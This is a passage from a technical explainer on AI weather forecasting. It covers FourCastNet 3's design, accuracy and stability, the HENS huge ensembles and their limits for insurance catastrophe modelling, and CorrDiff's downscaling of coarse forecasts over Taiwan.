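$$\widehat{(u * k)}{}_\ell^m = \hat u_\ell^m \, \hat k_\ell$$

The number depends only on $\ell$, which sets the size of the wave, so a global filter has to treat all directions alike. The local filters cover a small disc and add up the grid points inside it:

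$$(u * k)(x_i) \approx \sum_j k(R_i^{-1}x_j)\, u(x_j)\, \omega_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation that carries the filter from the North Pole to the point $x_i$, and $\omega_j$ is the area that grid point $j$ represents, so a point at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one at the equator. Local filters can be directional, which suits fronts and air flowing around mountains. Four local layers for every global one gave the best forecasts, and the final network has eight local and two global layers. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026), which describes Nvidia's open software for these operations, credits the combination with capturing both planet-wide waves and local features.

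Before these layers, the network reduces the map to half-degree resolution, handling each variable separately. This avoids the mixing of variables that later spoiled the learned compression in the Atlas experiments. The two teams disagree about what the model should predict. Atlas predicts the change over six hours. FourCastNet 3 predicts the whole new state, because Bonev and colleagues found that predicting the change was less stable in long runs, as artifacts in the current map pass straight into the next one. Both findings may be right, since the two models differ in many other ways.

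### How the members come to differ

At each step the network also receives eight maps of random noise. Each has patterns about twice as large as the one before, from tens of kilometres to thousands. Each map carries over about 37 per cent of its values to the next step and the rest is new, so the noise varies smoothly in space and time. As in the CRPS version of Atlas, each member needs only one pass through the network per step.

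Training rewards a low CRPS, but a CRPS computed point by point can't detect unrealistic maps. Bonev and colleagues note that shuffling a perfect ensemble's members separately at every point would leave the score unchanged.

Suppose two neighbouring towns will both have 10 degrees or both have 20, with equal chances. One ensemble has the members (10, 10) and (20, 20), and another has (10, 20) and (20, 10). Both ensembles give each town one forecast of 10 and one of 20, so their scores at each town are equal. They differ in the average of the two towns, which is 10 or 20 in the first ensemble and 15 in both members of the second. In either case, the ordinary CRPS of the average is 2.5 for the first ensemble and 5 for the second.

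Waves on a sphere are weighted averages of this kind over the whole globe. The researchers therefore compute the CRPS a second time, on the strength of every wave, and add it to the ordinary one. (The CRPS version of Atlas has a similar extra term, but it ignores where the waves are.)

Training had three stages. In the first, the researchers trained the network on single steps for 78 hours with 1,024 H100s, using hourly ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016. They used the ordinary CRPS with 16 members, since the fair version occasionally made early training unstable. They then switched to the fair version and trained the network on its own output, over four steps in the second stage and eight steps, or two days, in the third. The third stage used only data from 2012 to 2016, to bring the model closer to the present climate. Training took about 90,000 GPU-hours in total.

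### Accuracy, spread and sharpness

Bonev and colleagues scored 50-member forecasts from two start times a day throughout 2020, far more than the 28 dates in the Atlas test. FourCastNet 3 beat the IFS ENS, though it had the usual advantage of starting from ERA5. It falls behind the IFS ENS when it starts from HealDA's analyses. At short lead times it matched or slightly beat GenCast on 15 of 16 variables, but GenCast was better on temperature at two metres.

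GenCast was slightly ahead at longer lead times. The researchers suggest that its 12-hour steps help, because fewer steps accumulate less error. They also note that GenCast learns only from ERA5 states at midnight and noon, which tend to be the most accurate. In their introduction, they write that FourCastNet 3 "nearly matches" GenCast, which is a fair summary and more careful than the claim in their conclusion that it matches GenCast.

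Nvidia's *FourCastNet 3 Enables Fast and Accurate Large Ensemble Weather Forecasting* describes the spread-skill ratio as "consistently near one", although it also reports that the ensemble members are too far apart on the first day, too close together from then until about day eight, and close to the right distance apart after that. FourCastNet 3 cannot represent uncertainty in the initial condition, and the researchers think altering the starting states would improve the spread.

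Individual ensemble members stay sharp. After 15 days, their energy at each wavelength was within about 20 per cent of ERA5's, and the researchers saw no blurring even after 60 days. They report that GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS ensemble build up too much energy at small scales.

The results of an outside test agree on the amount of energy but not on how it moves between scales. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50-member ensembles for five days from one date in June 2021. The IFS ENS lost small-scale energy, as it should, because energy in the atmosphere passes on balance from small scales to large ones. FourCastNet 3 lost almost none and had an artificial peak at about 400 km. GenCast and the AIFS ensemble did worse and gained small-scale energy. The researchers suspect that the gain comes from the noise in those two models, which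 is unrelated from one point to the next, so smooth noise looks like a good choice. But the test covers a single date, and some of the energy that the IFS ENS lost may have been noise in its altered starting conditions, whereas FourCastNet 3 started from unaltered ones.

### "Up to 60x faster"

In its January announcement, Nvidia wrote that FourCastNet 3 surpasses conventional ensembles and rivals diffusion models while running "up to 60x faster than these approaches". The factor of 60 applies only to the physics-based IFS, and FourCastNet 3 is 8 times faster than the diffusion model GenCast.

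Both figures compare the time for one 15-day forecast, as given by Bonev and colleagues:

| Model | Time | Hardware | Grid | Maps produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 60 seconds | One H100 GPU | 28 km | Every 6 hours |
| GenCast | 8 minutes | One Cloud TPU v5, a Google AI chip | 28 km | Every 12 hours |
| IFS | About 1 hour | 96 AMD processors | 9 km | Not stated |

The arithmetic is correct, but the IFS does much more work because its grid has about six times as many points across the globe. On the other hand, it uses 96 processors for that hour. The paper's appendix describes the factor of 60 as a "computational cost 60x lower", but elapsed times on such different machines can't show that. The comparison with GenCast is more like-for-like and, if anything, understates FourCastNet 3's advantage, since FourCastNet 3 produces twice as many maps in an eighth of the time.

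In the first version of the abstract, Bonev and colleagues wrongly claimed that the model could produce a 90-day forecast in under 20 seconds, although the same text gave 64 seconds for 15 days. The current version gives under four minutes for 60 days, which roughly matches the 15-day figure.

The newer model ASTRA, from October 2026, makes fifty 15-day forecasts in 34 minutes on one consumer GPU, according to *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*. FourCastNet 3 would need about 50 minutes for the same forecasts on an H100, a far more expensive chip.

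### Why runs of several months break down

FourCastNet 3 fails if it runs for long enough. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 runs started from dates in 2021 and 2023, all of which broke down within two years. Of the 20 that began in 2021, 18 failed in the first year.

They traced the failures to a broken physical rule. A layer of air between two pressure levels is thicker when it is warm. For the layer between 100 and 50 hPa, high above the tropics,

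$$\Phi_{50} - \Phi_{100} = R\,\bar T \ln\frac{100}{50}$$

where $\Phi$ is geopotential, $R$ the gas constant for air and $\bar T$ the average temperature, slightly corrected for humidity. At −70 °C the layer is about 4.1 km thick, and each extra degree adds 20 metres. FourCastNet 3 predicts geopotential, temperature and humidity separately, and nothing in the network forces them to agree. In the 2021 runs, the mismatch over the tropics had reached the equivalent of 3.9 degrees when the overall imbalance crossed the researchers' warning threshold, compared with 1.6 degrees in ERA5. The failure followed a median of 66 days later.

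The earliest crossing came on day 37, and every run lasted at least 58 days after its crossing, so all 20 got past day 90. Nvidia's claim of stability for 60 days therefore holds, though not by a wide margin.

These tests also show that spherical geometry has limited benefit. The older spherical model behind FourCastNet 2 stayed stable for ten years but lost fine detail, with less than half of ERA5's wind energy at the smallest scales. Aurora, a transformer, was also stable for ten years. FourCastNet 3 still fails, even though its spherical design removes one source of error, the false geometry at the poles.

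Wang and colleagues, three of whom work at Nvidia, also offer a correction that needs no retraining. Once the mismatch crosses the threshold, their software moves geopotential up to a tenth of the way back towards balance at every step, and limits extreme tropical winds and surface temperatures. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, and each step needed about 8 per cent more computing. Seasonal forecasting remains difficult because the model receives no sea temperatures, so it has no direct information about an unusually warm or cold ocean.

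### Cyclones, coastal wind and a power grid

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues at the insurer AXA and the French institute Inria tested the model on tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023. They measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. FourCastNet 3 beat the IFS ENS on 58 per cent of 106 storms but lost to GenCast on 62 per cent. Global averages obscured two differences between FourCastNet 3 and GenCast. GenCast's CRPS was 3 to 5 per cent lower near the storms, compared with about 1 per cent lower over the whole globe, while FourCastNet 3 had the smaller average bias in peak wind for about the first six days.

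For ordinary wind, the best independent evidence comes from 12 weather stations among the fjords of Northern Norway. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared seven years of forecasts up to three days ahead. The root-mean-square error was 2.96 metres per second for FourCastNet 3, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.89 for ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The study used only one member of FourCastNet 3's ensemble, which puts the model at a disadvantage on this measure. FourCastNet 3 was the best of the three in strong winds, although all three badly underestimated them.

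According to Nvidia, Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, is working with Hitachi and using FourCastNet 3 and StormScope to improve its wind forecasts for the same day and the next. A grid operator has to line up other power stations for the hours when the wind drops, so a range of possible outcomes is more useful than a single number. FourCastNet 3 predicts wind at 100 metres, close to the height of a turbine's hub, and needs little enough computing power to run as a large ensemble whenever a new analysis arrives. Its 28 km grid should also be less of a limitation on open plains than among fjords. Nvidia gave no figures for how much the forecasts have improved.

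### When to choose it over Atlas

The interpolant version of Atlas is probably better than FourCastNet 3 for forecasting the coming week. Kossaifi and colleagues found that it beats GenCast for about seven days and that its ensemble members are only slightly too close together. FourCastNet 3 only roughly equals GenCast. The comparison is indirect because the two models were tested against GenCast on different dates. When both started from HealDA's analyses, they performed almost equally well.

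FourCastNet 3 is the better choice when a large ensemble matters more than the last few per cent of accuracy. A thousand 15-day forecasts take about 17 hours on one H100. The interpolant version of Atlas would need about 65 days on an A100, and a faster chip would close only part of that gap. The CRPS version of Atlas is closer in speed, at 3.3 minutes per forecast, but it is worse than GenCast on the first two days, when FourCastNet 3 does well. FourCastNet 3 is also the safer option for forecasts of three to eight weeks, because its developers tested it to 60 days and the published tests of Atlas stop at 15. Anyone who needs rainfall forecasts has to use Atlas or add a separate model.

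## Very large ensembles and insurance risk

FourCastNet 3 can make a thousand 15-day forecasts in less than a day on one chip. Most users don't need that many, but insurers might. Premiums cover the claims of an ordinary year, but an exceptional year can bankrupt an insurer. The reinsurer Gen Re, which insures other insurers, notes that rare losses often determine an insurer's loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) and how much capital it has to hold.

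### From a storm to a loss

Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models, which have three parts. The hazard is a catalogue of thousands of possible storms or floods, with the wind speed or water depth at every location. The exposure is a list of the insured buildings with their positions, values and types of construction. The vulnerability describes how much damage a given wind speed or water depth does to each type of building. The software combines the three to calculate the damage from each event, applies the policy terms, and adds up the losses for each simulated year.

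Suppose the catalogue covers 10,000 simulated years and the insurer ranks them by total loss. The probability that a year's loss will equal or exceed the 50th largest is 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200. A loss of that size has a return period of 200 years, though such years don't come at regular intervals. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years is $1 - 0.995^{30}$, or about 14 per cent. The European Union's Solvency II rules base an insurer's capital requirement on a 1-in-200-year loss.

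The weather record is too short to provide these figures directly. Forty years of good satellite coverage have only an 18 per cent chance of containing a 200-year event, and even if they do, nobody can tell from the record whether it was a 50-year event or a 500-year one. Insurers therefore add artificial events, traditionally by using statistics to vary past storms. Nvidia's *Spotlight*, an article about its work with the French insurer AXA, criticizes this method because the varied storms may be physically impossible and the method can't capture links between events, such as one hurricane following another. Physics-based simulations avoid both problems, but simulating thousands of years is very expensive.

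AI weather models could supply the hazard catalogue more cheaply. They don't help with exposure or vulnerability.

### Why 50 members are too few

Suppose that, given today's atmosphere, a disastrous outcome next week has a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the model is perfect and its members are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 members contains the disaster is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

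If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, about 19 out of 20 ensembles with 50 members would not show it. The remaining one would usually show it in a single member, which implies a chance of 1 in 50, twenty times too high.

An ensemble of 7,000 members would contain about seven cases. That number also depends on luck. For an event of probability $p$ and an ensemble of $n$ members, the typical error of the estimated probability, relative to its true value, is

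$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.999}{7}} \approx 0.38$$

or 38 per cent. The ensemble will typically contain between four and ten cases. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take about 100,000 members.

### How to make 7,424 different forecasts

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, Nvidia and several universities built an ensemble of this size and called it Huge Ensembles, or HENS. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which uses a large, 1.1-billion-parameter version of the spherical network behind FourCastNet 2. Unlike FourCastNet 3, this network has no random element, so the researchers had to create the differences between members.

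They did this partly by training copies of the network from scratch on the same ERA5 data, each starting with different random weights. The trained copies had different weights but fit past weather about equally well, and the differences between their forecasts reflect uncertainty about the model. The ensemble's spread stopped growing at about 29 copies, so the researchers used 29.

Mahesh and colleagues also varied the starting state, using bred vectors, a method that the US weather service once used for its own ensemble. Adding random noise alone doesn't work well, because AI forecasts that start from slightly noisy states stay too close together. To breed the vectors, the researchers begin shortly before the start of the forecast and add smooth random noise to Z500. They run the network forward six hours with and without the noise, and subtract one result from the other. They scale this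 difference to a fixed size, about a third of the network's typical error after two days, and add it to the real atmospheric state at the next step. After three rounds, the fastest-growing patterns dominate, and these are the errors most likely to spoil a forecast. The researchers then add the final pattern to the starting state for one member and subtract it for another.

The ensemble needs to vary both the networks and the starting states. Its members were too alike in the first days when 29 networks shared one starting state, and after three to five days when one network ran from many starting states. For each network, the full ensemble adds and subtracts each of 128 bred vectors, which gives 128 × 2 × 29 = 7,424 members.

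In tests on weather from 2020, a 58-member version of HENS was less accurate than the IFS ENS on most variables, trailing it by 12 to 18 hours of lead time, but was as accurate on wind near the ground. For rare events, getting the spread about right matters more than accuracy, and after ten days the spread of the 58 members roughly matched their errors.

### What the large ensemble caught

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, ran all 7,424 members from each of the 92 days of June, July and August 2023, at that time the hottest summer on record. Each start date took 45 minutes on 256 A100 GPUs, and the whole summer took 18,432 GPU-hours. Training the 29 networks, a one-time step, had taken about 119,000 GPU-hours. The output was harder to manage than the computation. They saved only 12 variables, which filled about two petabytes; saving every variable would have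 taken 25. They released the trained networks and the code so that others can regenerate the members they need instead of downloading them.

The size of the ensemble was chosen by assuming that its forecasts follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the most extreme of 50 members is typically a little over two standard deviations from the average, and the most extreme of 7,000 is about four. Reaching five would take more than a million members.

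The extra members can capture extremes that a smaller ensemble misses. On 23 August 2023, the temperature in Kansas City, Missouri, reached 34 °C with a dew point of 25 °C, and the combined heat and humidity felt like 43 °C. Ten days earlier, some HENS members had predicted both the temperature and the dew point, but none of the 50 IFS ENS members had. Other HENS members predicted a hotter and drier heatwave, which would have been worse for crops and wildfire risk, and some predicted no heatwave at all.

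A large ensemble also gives more precise probabilities for less unusual events. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members predicted extreme heat, a chance of 17 per cent. In the full ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 did, or 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.6 to 28 per cent for the small ensemble and from 17.1 to 18.9 per cent for the large one. These intervals account for the random sampling of ensemble members but not for errors in the model.

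The CRPS, an average score, improved by less than 5 per cent, because 58 members already describe the middle of the distribution well. When extreme heat occurred, the members that had predicted it described its severity about 20 per cent better in the large ensemble than in the small one. A model can also improve that score by predicting extremes too often, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because HENS was as reliable overall as the small ensemble. The researchers needed nearly the whole ensemble to estimate the level that only one member in a thousand exceeds. They needed only about 3,000 members when they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values in a sample.

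The researchers also counted how often the weather turned out warmer than every ensemble member had predicted, looking only at places and times that were warmer than average. In 3.5 per cent of these cases, no IFS ENS member was warm enough, but at least one HENS member was in the large majority of them. In 0.32 per cent of cases, an IFS ENS member was warm enough but no HENS member was.

Nvidia promoted the method in a September 2025 article, *Predict Extreme Weather Events in Minutes Without a Supercomputer*, which claims that HENS catches "96% of rare but severe extreme weather events that other models usually miss". In the research paper, 96 per cent is the share of warm cases that both ensembles caught, and most of those cases were not severe. The article also gives figures of 27,000 years of data and 20 petabytes, while the paper gives 28,050 years and about two petabytes saved.

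### Thousands of summers from one summer

An insurer cannot use the 28,050 simulated years in HENS to look up the 1,000-year heatwave. The total comes from adding up 15-day forecasts that all start from the real weather of summer 2023, so they show how else that summer could have gone from day to day. HENS therefore estimates only the chance of a heatwave given the weather already in place, which can differ greatly from its long-term frequency. A heatwave that occurs once in 50 years may have a 30 per cent chance when the right weather pattern is already present.

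In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) ask how much hotter that summer could have been. They call the forecasts storylines and write that estimating return periods would require more start dates and longer runs.

The HENS researchers also tested whether extreme value theory could replace the extra members. They took the highest temperature that each of the 50 IFS ENS members reached at each place during the summer in ten-day forecasts, then extrapolated to the level that one member in a thousand would exceed. HENS produced a higher level across 30.6 per cent of the world's land, usually by 1 to 3 °C. This could mean that extrapolation underestimates the extremes, or that the two models differ.

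A second comparison used only HENS, which removed the difference between models. Extrapolating from 58 of its members gave a level almost 0.25 °C below that of the full ensemble on average, and 4 °C below in some places. The 95 per cent intervals were about 3 °C wide but contained the full ensemble's value at only 91.7 per cent of points. Extrapolation from a small ensemble therefore works reasonably well on average but is too uncertain for a particular place.

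HENS also shows how widely the path of a tropical cyclone can vary. Zeba, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts*, followed thousands of alternative versions of 34 cyclones from the same summer. If a storm wandered at random, like a speck of dust in water, the typical distance between its alternative positions would grow by 41 per cent each time the elapsed time doubled. The distances grew faster than that, nearly doubling for some storms. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about tracks is appreciably larger than earlier estimates suggested. For an insurer, this means a single storm threatens a longer stretch of coast. The result depends partly on the tracking program TempestExtremes, which detected 92 per cent of the real storms in ERA5 after the researchers adjusted it to that summer.

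Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for disasters directly instead of looking for them among thousands of ensemble members. They repeatedly make small changes to the starting state of a real storm until the forecast produces the outcome they want. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but in their altered simulation it turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal name insurance as one use. Because the method shows that such a storm is plausible but not how likely it is, an insurer could use it for stress tests but not to set premiums.

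### AXA's hurricanes

*Spotlight* describes two ways AXA uses the HENS method to study hurricanes. In the first, AXA's researchers simulate real hurricanes that are not in the training data. They start the simulations of each hurricane at several times, from two days before the storm forms to one day before it reaches land, and compare the simulated tracks with the real one. For Hurricane Milton, which took an unusual path across the Gulf of Mexico to Florida in October 2024, the simulations reproduced the track, but the winds were somewhat too weak. The alternative tracks hit other parts of Florida and the southern coast. For Hurricane Helene, the researchers started a 1,024-member ensemble 39 hours before the storm was strong enough to be named.

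The second experiment simulates whole hurricane seasons. AXA's researchers start six-week runs at two-week intervals through the season, using the weather of many different years. They discard the first week of each run, to let the simulated weather drift away from its starting point, and count the hurricanes that form in the next four weeks. This is much closer to the design Risser and colleagues recommend for return periods. The simulated tracks resembled the historical pattern but covered a wider range. Meynadier, an AXA researcher, describes the new storms as synthetic hurricanes that nobody has observed.

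The main attraction is speed, since the network simulates a year in 12.8 minutes on one GPU and a thousand years in about nine days. But Nvidia says the surface winds still need bias correction and finer local detail before AXA can use them to assess risk. The HENS networks, like FourCastNet 3, also lack sea temperatures as an input, even though warm water supplies a hurricane's energy.

In January 2026, Nvidia described AXA's work as part of a research and development programme for evaluating models, developing methods and comparing them with existing techniques. The work as described does not extend to using the simulated hurricanes to price policies.

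### JBA's floods

JBA Risk Management, a British company that builds flood models for insurers, has extended the method from weather towards flood damage. In *AI weather forecasting*, Ashcroft and Poulston describe a trial on the Elbe, which flows through the Czech Republic and Germany. JBA estimates that flooding there affected about 221,000 people in the winter of 2023–24, the second-highest figure for any winter since 1981. The flooding was caused by persistent moderate rain on ground already saturated after a wet year, rather than by a single storm.

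JBA and Nvidia simulated 1,008 alternative versions of that winter. JBA used one model to estimate river flow from the simulated rain and a second to convert the flow into water depth, then counted the people in places where the water was more than 20 cm deep. In the worst simulated winter, floods affected about three times as many people as in reality, and one storm in late January caused 98 per cent of the harm. The fourth-worst winter had three smaller floods in quick succession and affected more than twice as many people as the real one. A catalogue of separate storms could easily miss a winter like this, because the damage depends on how wet the ground already is.

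The trial shows that AI-generated weather can drive a full flood model, but there are reasons not to rely on the figures yet. Each run lasted three months, while the published tests of HENS cover only 15 days. The HENS networks in those tests don't predict rain, so the rainfall presumably came from an additional model, which Ashcroft and Poulston don't describe. The figure of three times as many people comes from one simulated winter out of 1,008, so it is weak evidence of how likely such a winter is. JBA calls the work a trial and doesn't report using it for premiums or capital.

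S&P Global Energy, which sells data and analysis, uses a different part of Earth-2, CorrDiff. According to Nvidia, S&P applies it to climate data to assess local risks.

### More members don't correct a biased model

A larger ensemble reduces the error that comes from having too few members, but it does not correct errors in the model itself. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the model is 1 °C too cool. A high temperature with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 then appears in only about 1 in 3,200 members. An ensemble of 7,000 would contain about two such cases instead of seven. A million members would make the estimated probability more precise, but it would still be about a third of the true value.

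The misses in HENS show how much of this problem remains. If the weather behaved like one more member of the ensemble, the chance of it falling above or below all $n$ members would be

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Even if an ensemble had no flaws, chance would put some observations outside its range, about 3.9 per cent of them with 50 members and 0.03 per cent with 7,424. Risser and colleagues report that 5.8 per cent of observed temperatures over land were outside the range of the IFS ENS, and 0.6 per cent were outside the range of HENS. Most of the misses in the smaller ensemble are therefore due to its size. Observations fell outside the HENS range about 20 times as often as chance would explain. The misses that chance doesn't explain must come from flaws in the ensemble itself, such as biases or too little spread in some places.

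Risser and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. The highest temperatures in the IFS ENS and in a 58-member subset of HENS differed by more than 2 °C over more than half of the land, and the IFS ENS was usually warmer. Nearly all of the difference disappeared once the researchers removed the gap between the two models' averages, so the models largely agree on how much hotter than average it can get. The cause of the gap is unknown. One possible cause is that HENS receives no information about the land surface, such as soil moisture, while the IFS includes a full land model.

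### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A bias in the average is fairly easy to correct because there are plenty of ordinary days to measure it on. The more serious worry for insurers is that a network trained on about 40 years of weather may not be able to produce events much stronger than any in that record.

In a 2025 study summarized in a 2026 Society of Actuaries essay, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet without the strongest cyclones. When they removed all category 3 to 5 storms from the training data, the network could not forecast category 5 storms. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, which suggests that it can apply what it learns in one region to another. For insurers, this means the model may produce a realistic category 5 storm on a coast that has never had one, provided that such storms have occurred elsewhere,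 but it may not produce realistic storms stronger than any on record.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 without removing any data. They found that physics-based models forecast real record-breaking weather better than AI models did.

Chalumeau and colleagues respond that much of this evidence comes from models that make a single forecast, and that newer AI ensembles should be tested separately. They tested Google's FGN and an updated GenCast on cyclones from 2025. FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the IFS ENS did for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. Both models' advantage over the IFS ENS was larger near cyclones than in global averages. It would be expected to be smaller there if AI models failed whenever the weather became extreme. However, they also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which the American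 physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles.

Both AI models made the peak winds too weak at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ENS stayed within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analysis. The AI storms were similar in strength to those in ERA5, which also makes cyclones too weak, even though Google had also trained the models on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. The researchers suspect that ERA5 had a lasting influence on the models but haven't shown that it caused the weak winds. The AI storms were otherwise realistic, with stronger winds accompanying lower pressure almost as consistently as in ECMWF's analysis.

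Underestimated winds are a bigger problem for loss estimates than for forecasts. If damage rises with the cube of wind speed, winds that are 10 per cent too low reduce the estimated loss by 27 per cent. An insurer could raise the simulated winds to match past storms, but it would have no observations to check the correction for a storm stronger than any on record. The results for 2025 don't show whether the correction would work for such a storm either, because the models' training data included storms of every category. Those results show that AI ensembles can be good at predicting where a strong cyclone will go, but not whether they can estimate how strong the worst one could be.

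### What insurers would need before relying on it

The essay from the Society of Actuaries recommends using AI models for typical conditions and physics-based models for the rarest events. This is almost the reverse of the case for HENS, which is that physics-based models take too much computing power to simulate enough rare events. But Mahesh and colleagues suggest using large AI ensembles alongside physics-based models rather than as a replacement.

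Researchers at the UT Jackson School of Geosciences in Texas are running more than 2,500 physics-based simulations of the years 1979 to 2023, about 110,000 years of weather in total, for Verisk, a company that builds catastrophe models. Verisk then uses AI to make the output more accurate and detailed. The rare events come from a physics-based model, so they don't depend on what a neural network learned from a short record, though the physics-based model has its own biases. The simulations take a very large amount of supercomputer time.

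All of these catalogues are difficult to check because there are few real examples of the events that matter most. AI makes this harder because training uses up about forty years of observations. *Generating huge ensembles using SFNOs* (Mahesh, 2025), the journal version of the second HENS paper, proposes training the networks on detailed physics-based simulations instead, which would leave the whole observed record for testing. Another proposal is to treat a long physics-based simulation as if it were the real world and check whether the network gets the simulation's rare events right.

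Insurers in the European Union that use their own model to calculate their capital requirement need a supervisor's approval and must show that the model is sound, even if they bought part of it from another company. An insurer using AI-generated storms would have to justify both their frequency and their strength, and the published work on HENS doesn't support either for a 200-year loss.

Large ensembles may be useful sooner for a storm that is already on its way. Gen Re suggests that frequent, cheap forecasts could help insurers set aside money for claims while a catastrophe is unfolding. They could also help insurers adjust parametric policies, which pay a fixed amount when, for example, the wind passes a certain speed. To decide how much to set aside, an insurer needs the probability of damage given today's weather, which HENS was designed to estimate. The insurer can also compare the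 forecast with the actual claims soon afterwards.

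## Adding local detail to a coarse forecast

The global models in Nvidia's collection have grid boxes no smaller than about 28 km across. Each box has a single temperature, wind and height above sea level, which causes large errors in mountains. Air cools by about 6.5 °C for every kilometre of height, so a village 1 km below the average height of its box can be 6.5 °C warmer than the forecast. Sea breezes and valley winds often fit inside one box, and so do most thunderstorm cells.

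Regional physics models capture more of this, but the computation they need rises steeply with resolution. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many boxes and requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows eightfold. Going from 25 km to 2 km over the same area multiplies it by $12.5^3$, or about 2,000. Weather agencies therefore keep their detailed ensembles small or short. Switzerland's weather agency runs 11 members at 1 km for 33 hours and 21 members at 2 km for five days, according to *Varda-single-1.0* (2026). In *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026), one member of a regional physics model took about 24 hours on a computing cluster, while a diffusion model made 50-member ensembles in 10 minutes.

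### How CorrDiff works

CorrDiff, short for corrective diffusion, learns from coarse maps paired with detailed maps of the same hour from a regional physics model. In *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023) first tried to generate the detailed map directly with a diffusion model, but training was slow and the maps had incoherent structures. The researchers suspect that the input and output were too different, especially for radar reflectivity (the strength of the radar echo from rain), which the coarse data do not include, so they split the task in two.

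A U-Net first predicts the average of all the detailed maps that could go with the coarse one. It can learn whatever the large-scale weather and the geography determine, such as colder air along a ridge. Showers whose position it can't predict come out as a blur.

A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it in 18 steps, guided by the coarse map and the U-Net's prediction. The result is a correction, which the software adds to the prediction. Different noise puts the showers in different places and so gives another ensemble member. If $y$ is the coarse map and $x$ the detailed one, then

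$$x = \mu(y) + r, \qquad \mu(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted average and $r$ the sampled correction, or residual. The split makes training easier because the residual varies less than the weather itself:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid y)\big]$$

For example, if the wind at one place has a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 m/s) and the coarse map explains 20 of that variance, the residual has a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 m/s. The diffusion model can then work with less noise. In the real data, the split removed most variation at large scales, so the diffusion model mainly has to learn local patterns. The argument assumes that the U-Net finds the true average. The diffusion model has to correct any error the U-Net makes.

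### The Taiwan study

Mardani and colleagues, from Nvidia and Taiwan's Central Weather Administration, developed CorrDiff for Taiwan and the surrounding sea. From 12 ERA5 variables at 25 km, the model learned to produce maps like those from WRF, a widely used regional physics model that the agency runs at 2 km with radar observations. They trained CorrDiff on about 24,000 hourly maps from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on 205 random times in 2021. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) for single predictions and the CRPS for the ensemble, which are on the same scale.

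| Method | Measure | Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | Temperature (°C) | East–west wind (m/s) | North–south wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, interpolated | Absolute error | None | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| U-Net alone | Absolute error | 2.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| CorrDiff, average of 32 members | Absolute error | 2.54 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| CorrDiff, 32 members | CRPS | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

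The U-Net, rather than the diffusion model, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the best single guess. It reduces the temperature error by a third but the wind errors by only 5 or 6 per cent. CorrDiff's CRPS is 14 per cent lower than the U-Net's error for temperature and about 22 per cent lower for wind. The U-Net's error is easy to beat on this score, since almost any sensible spread around its prediction would have lowered it. If the errors followed a bell curve and the spread matched them exactly, the CRPS would be 29 per cent lower than the U-Net's error.

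The spread was too small for most variables, and the true value often fell outside the range of all 32 members. Mardani and colleagues suggest several causes in how the diffusion model was trained. Google's explanation for narrow ensembles may also apply, because the diffusion model learns from the U-Net's errors on data the U-Net was trained on, and those errors may be unusually small.

The diffusion model mainly makes the maps more realistic by restoring much of the small-scale variation that the U-Net's maps lack. It helps most with radar reflectivity and least with temperature, which depends mostly on the height of the ground.

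Typhoons were a harder test, because the training data contained only 22 hourly maps of them, from five storms. For Typhoon Haikui in 2023, CorrDiff corrected about half the error in ERA5. The strongest winds, averaged around the storm, were 22 m/s at 75 km from the centre in ERA5, 33 m/s at 50 km in CorrDiff and 45 m/s at 25 km in WRF. Typhoon Chanthu in 2021 was at times less than a third as strong in ERA5 as in WRF, and CorrDiff mostly failed to recover its strength. CorrDiff also shrinks every typhoon, even those that are already the right size or too small.

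### Versions for other regions

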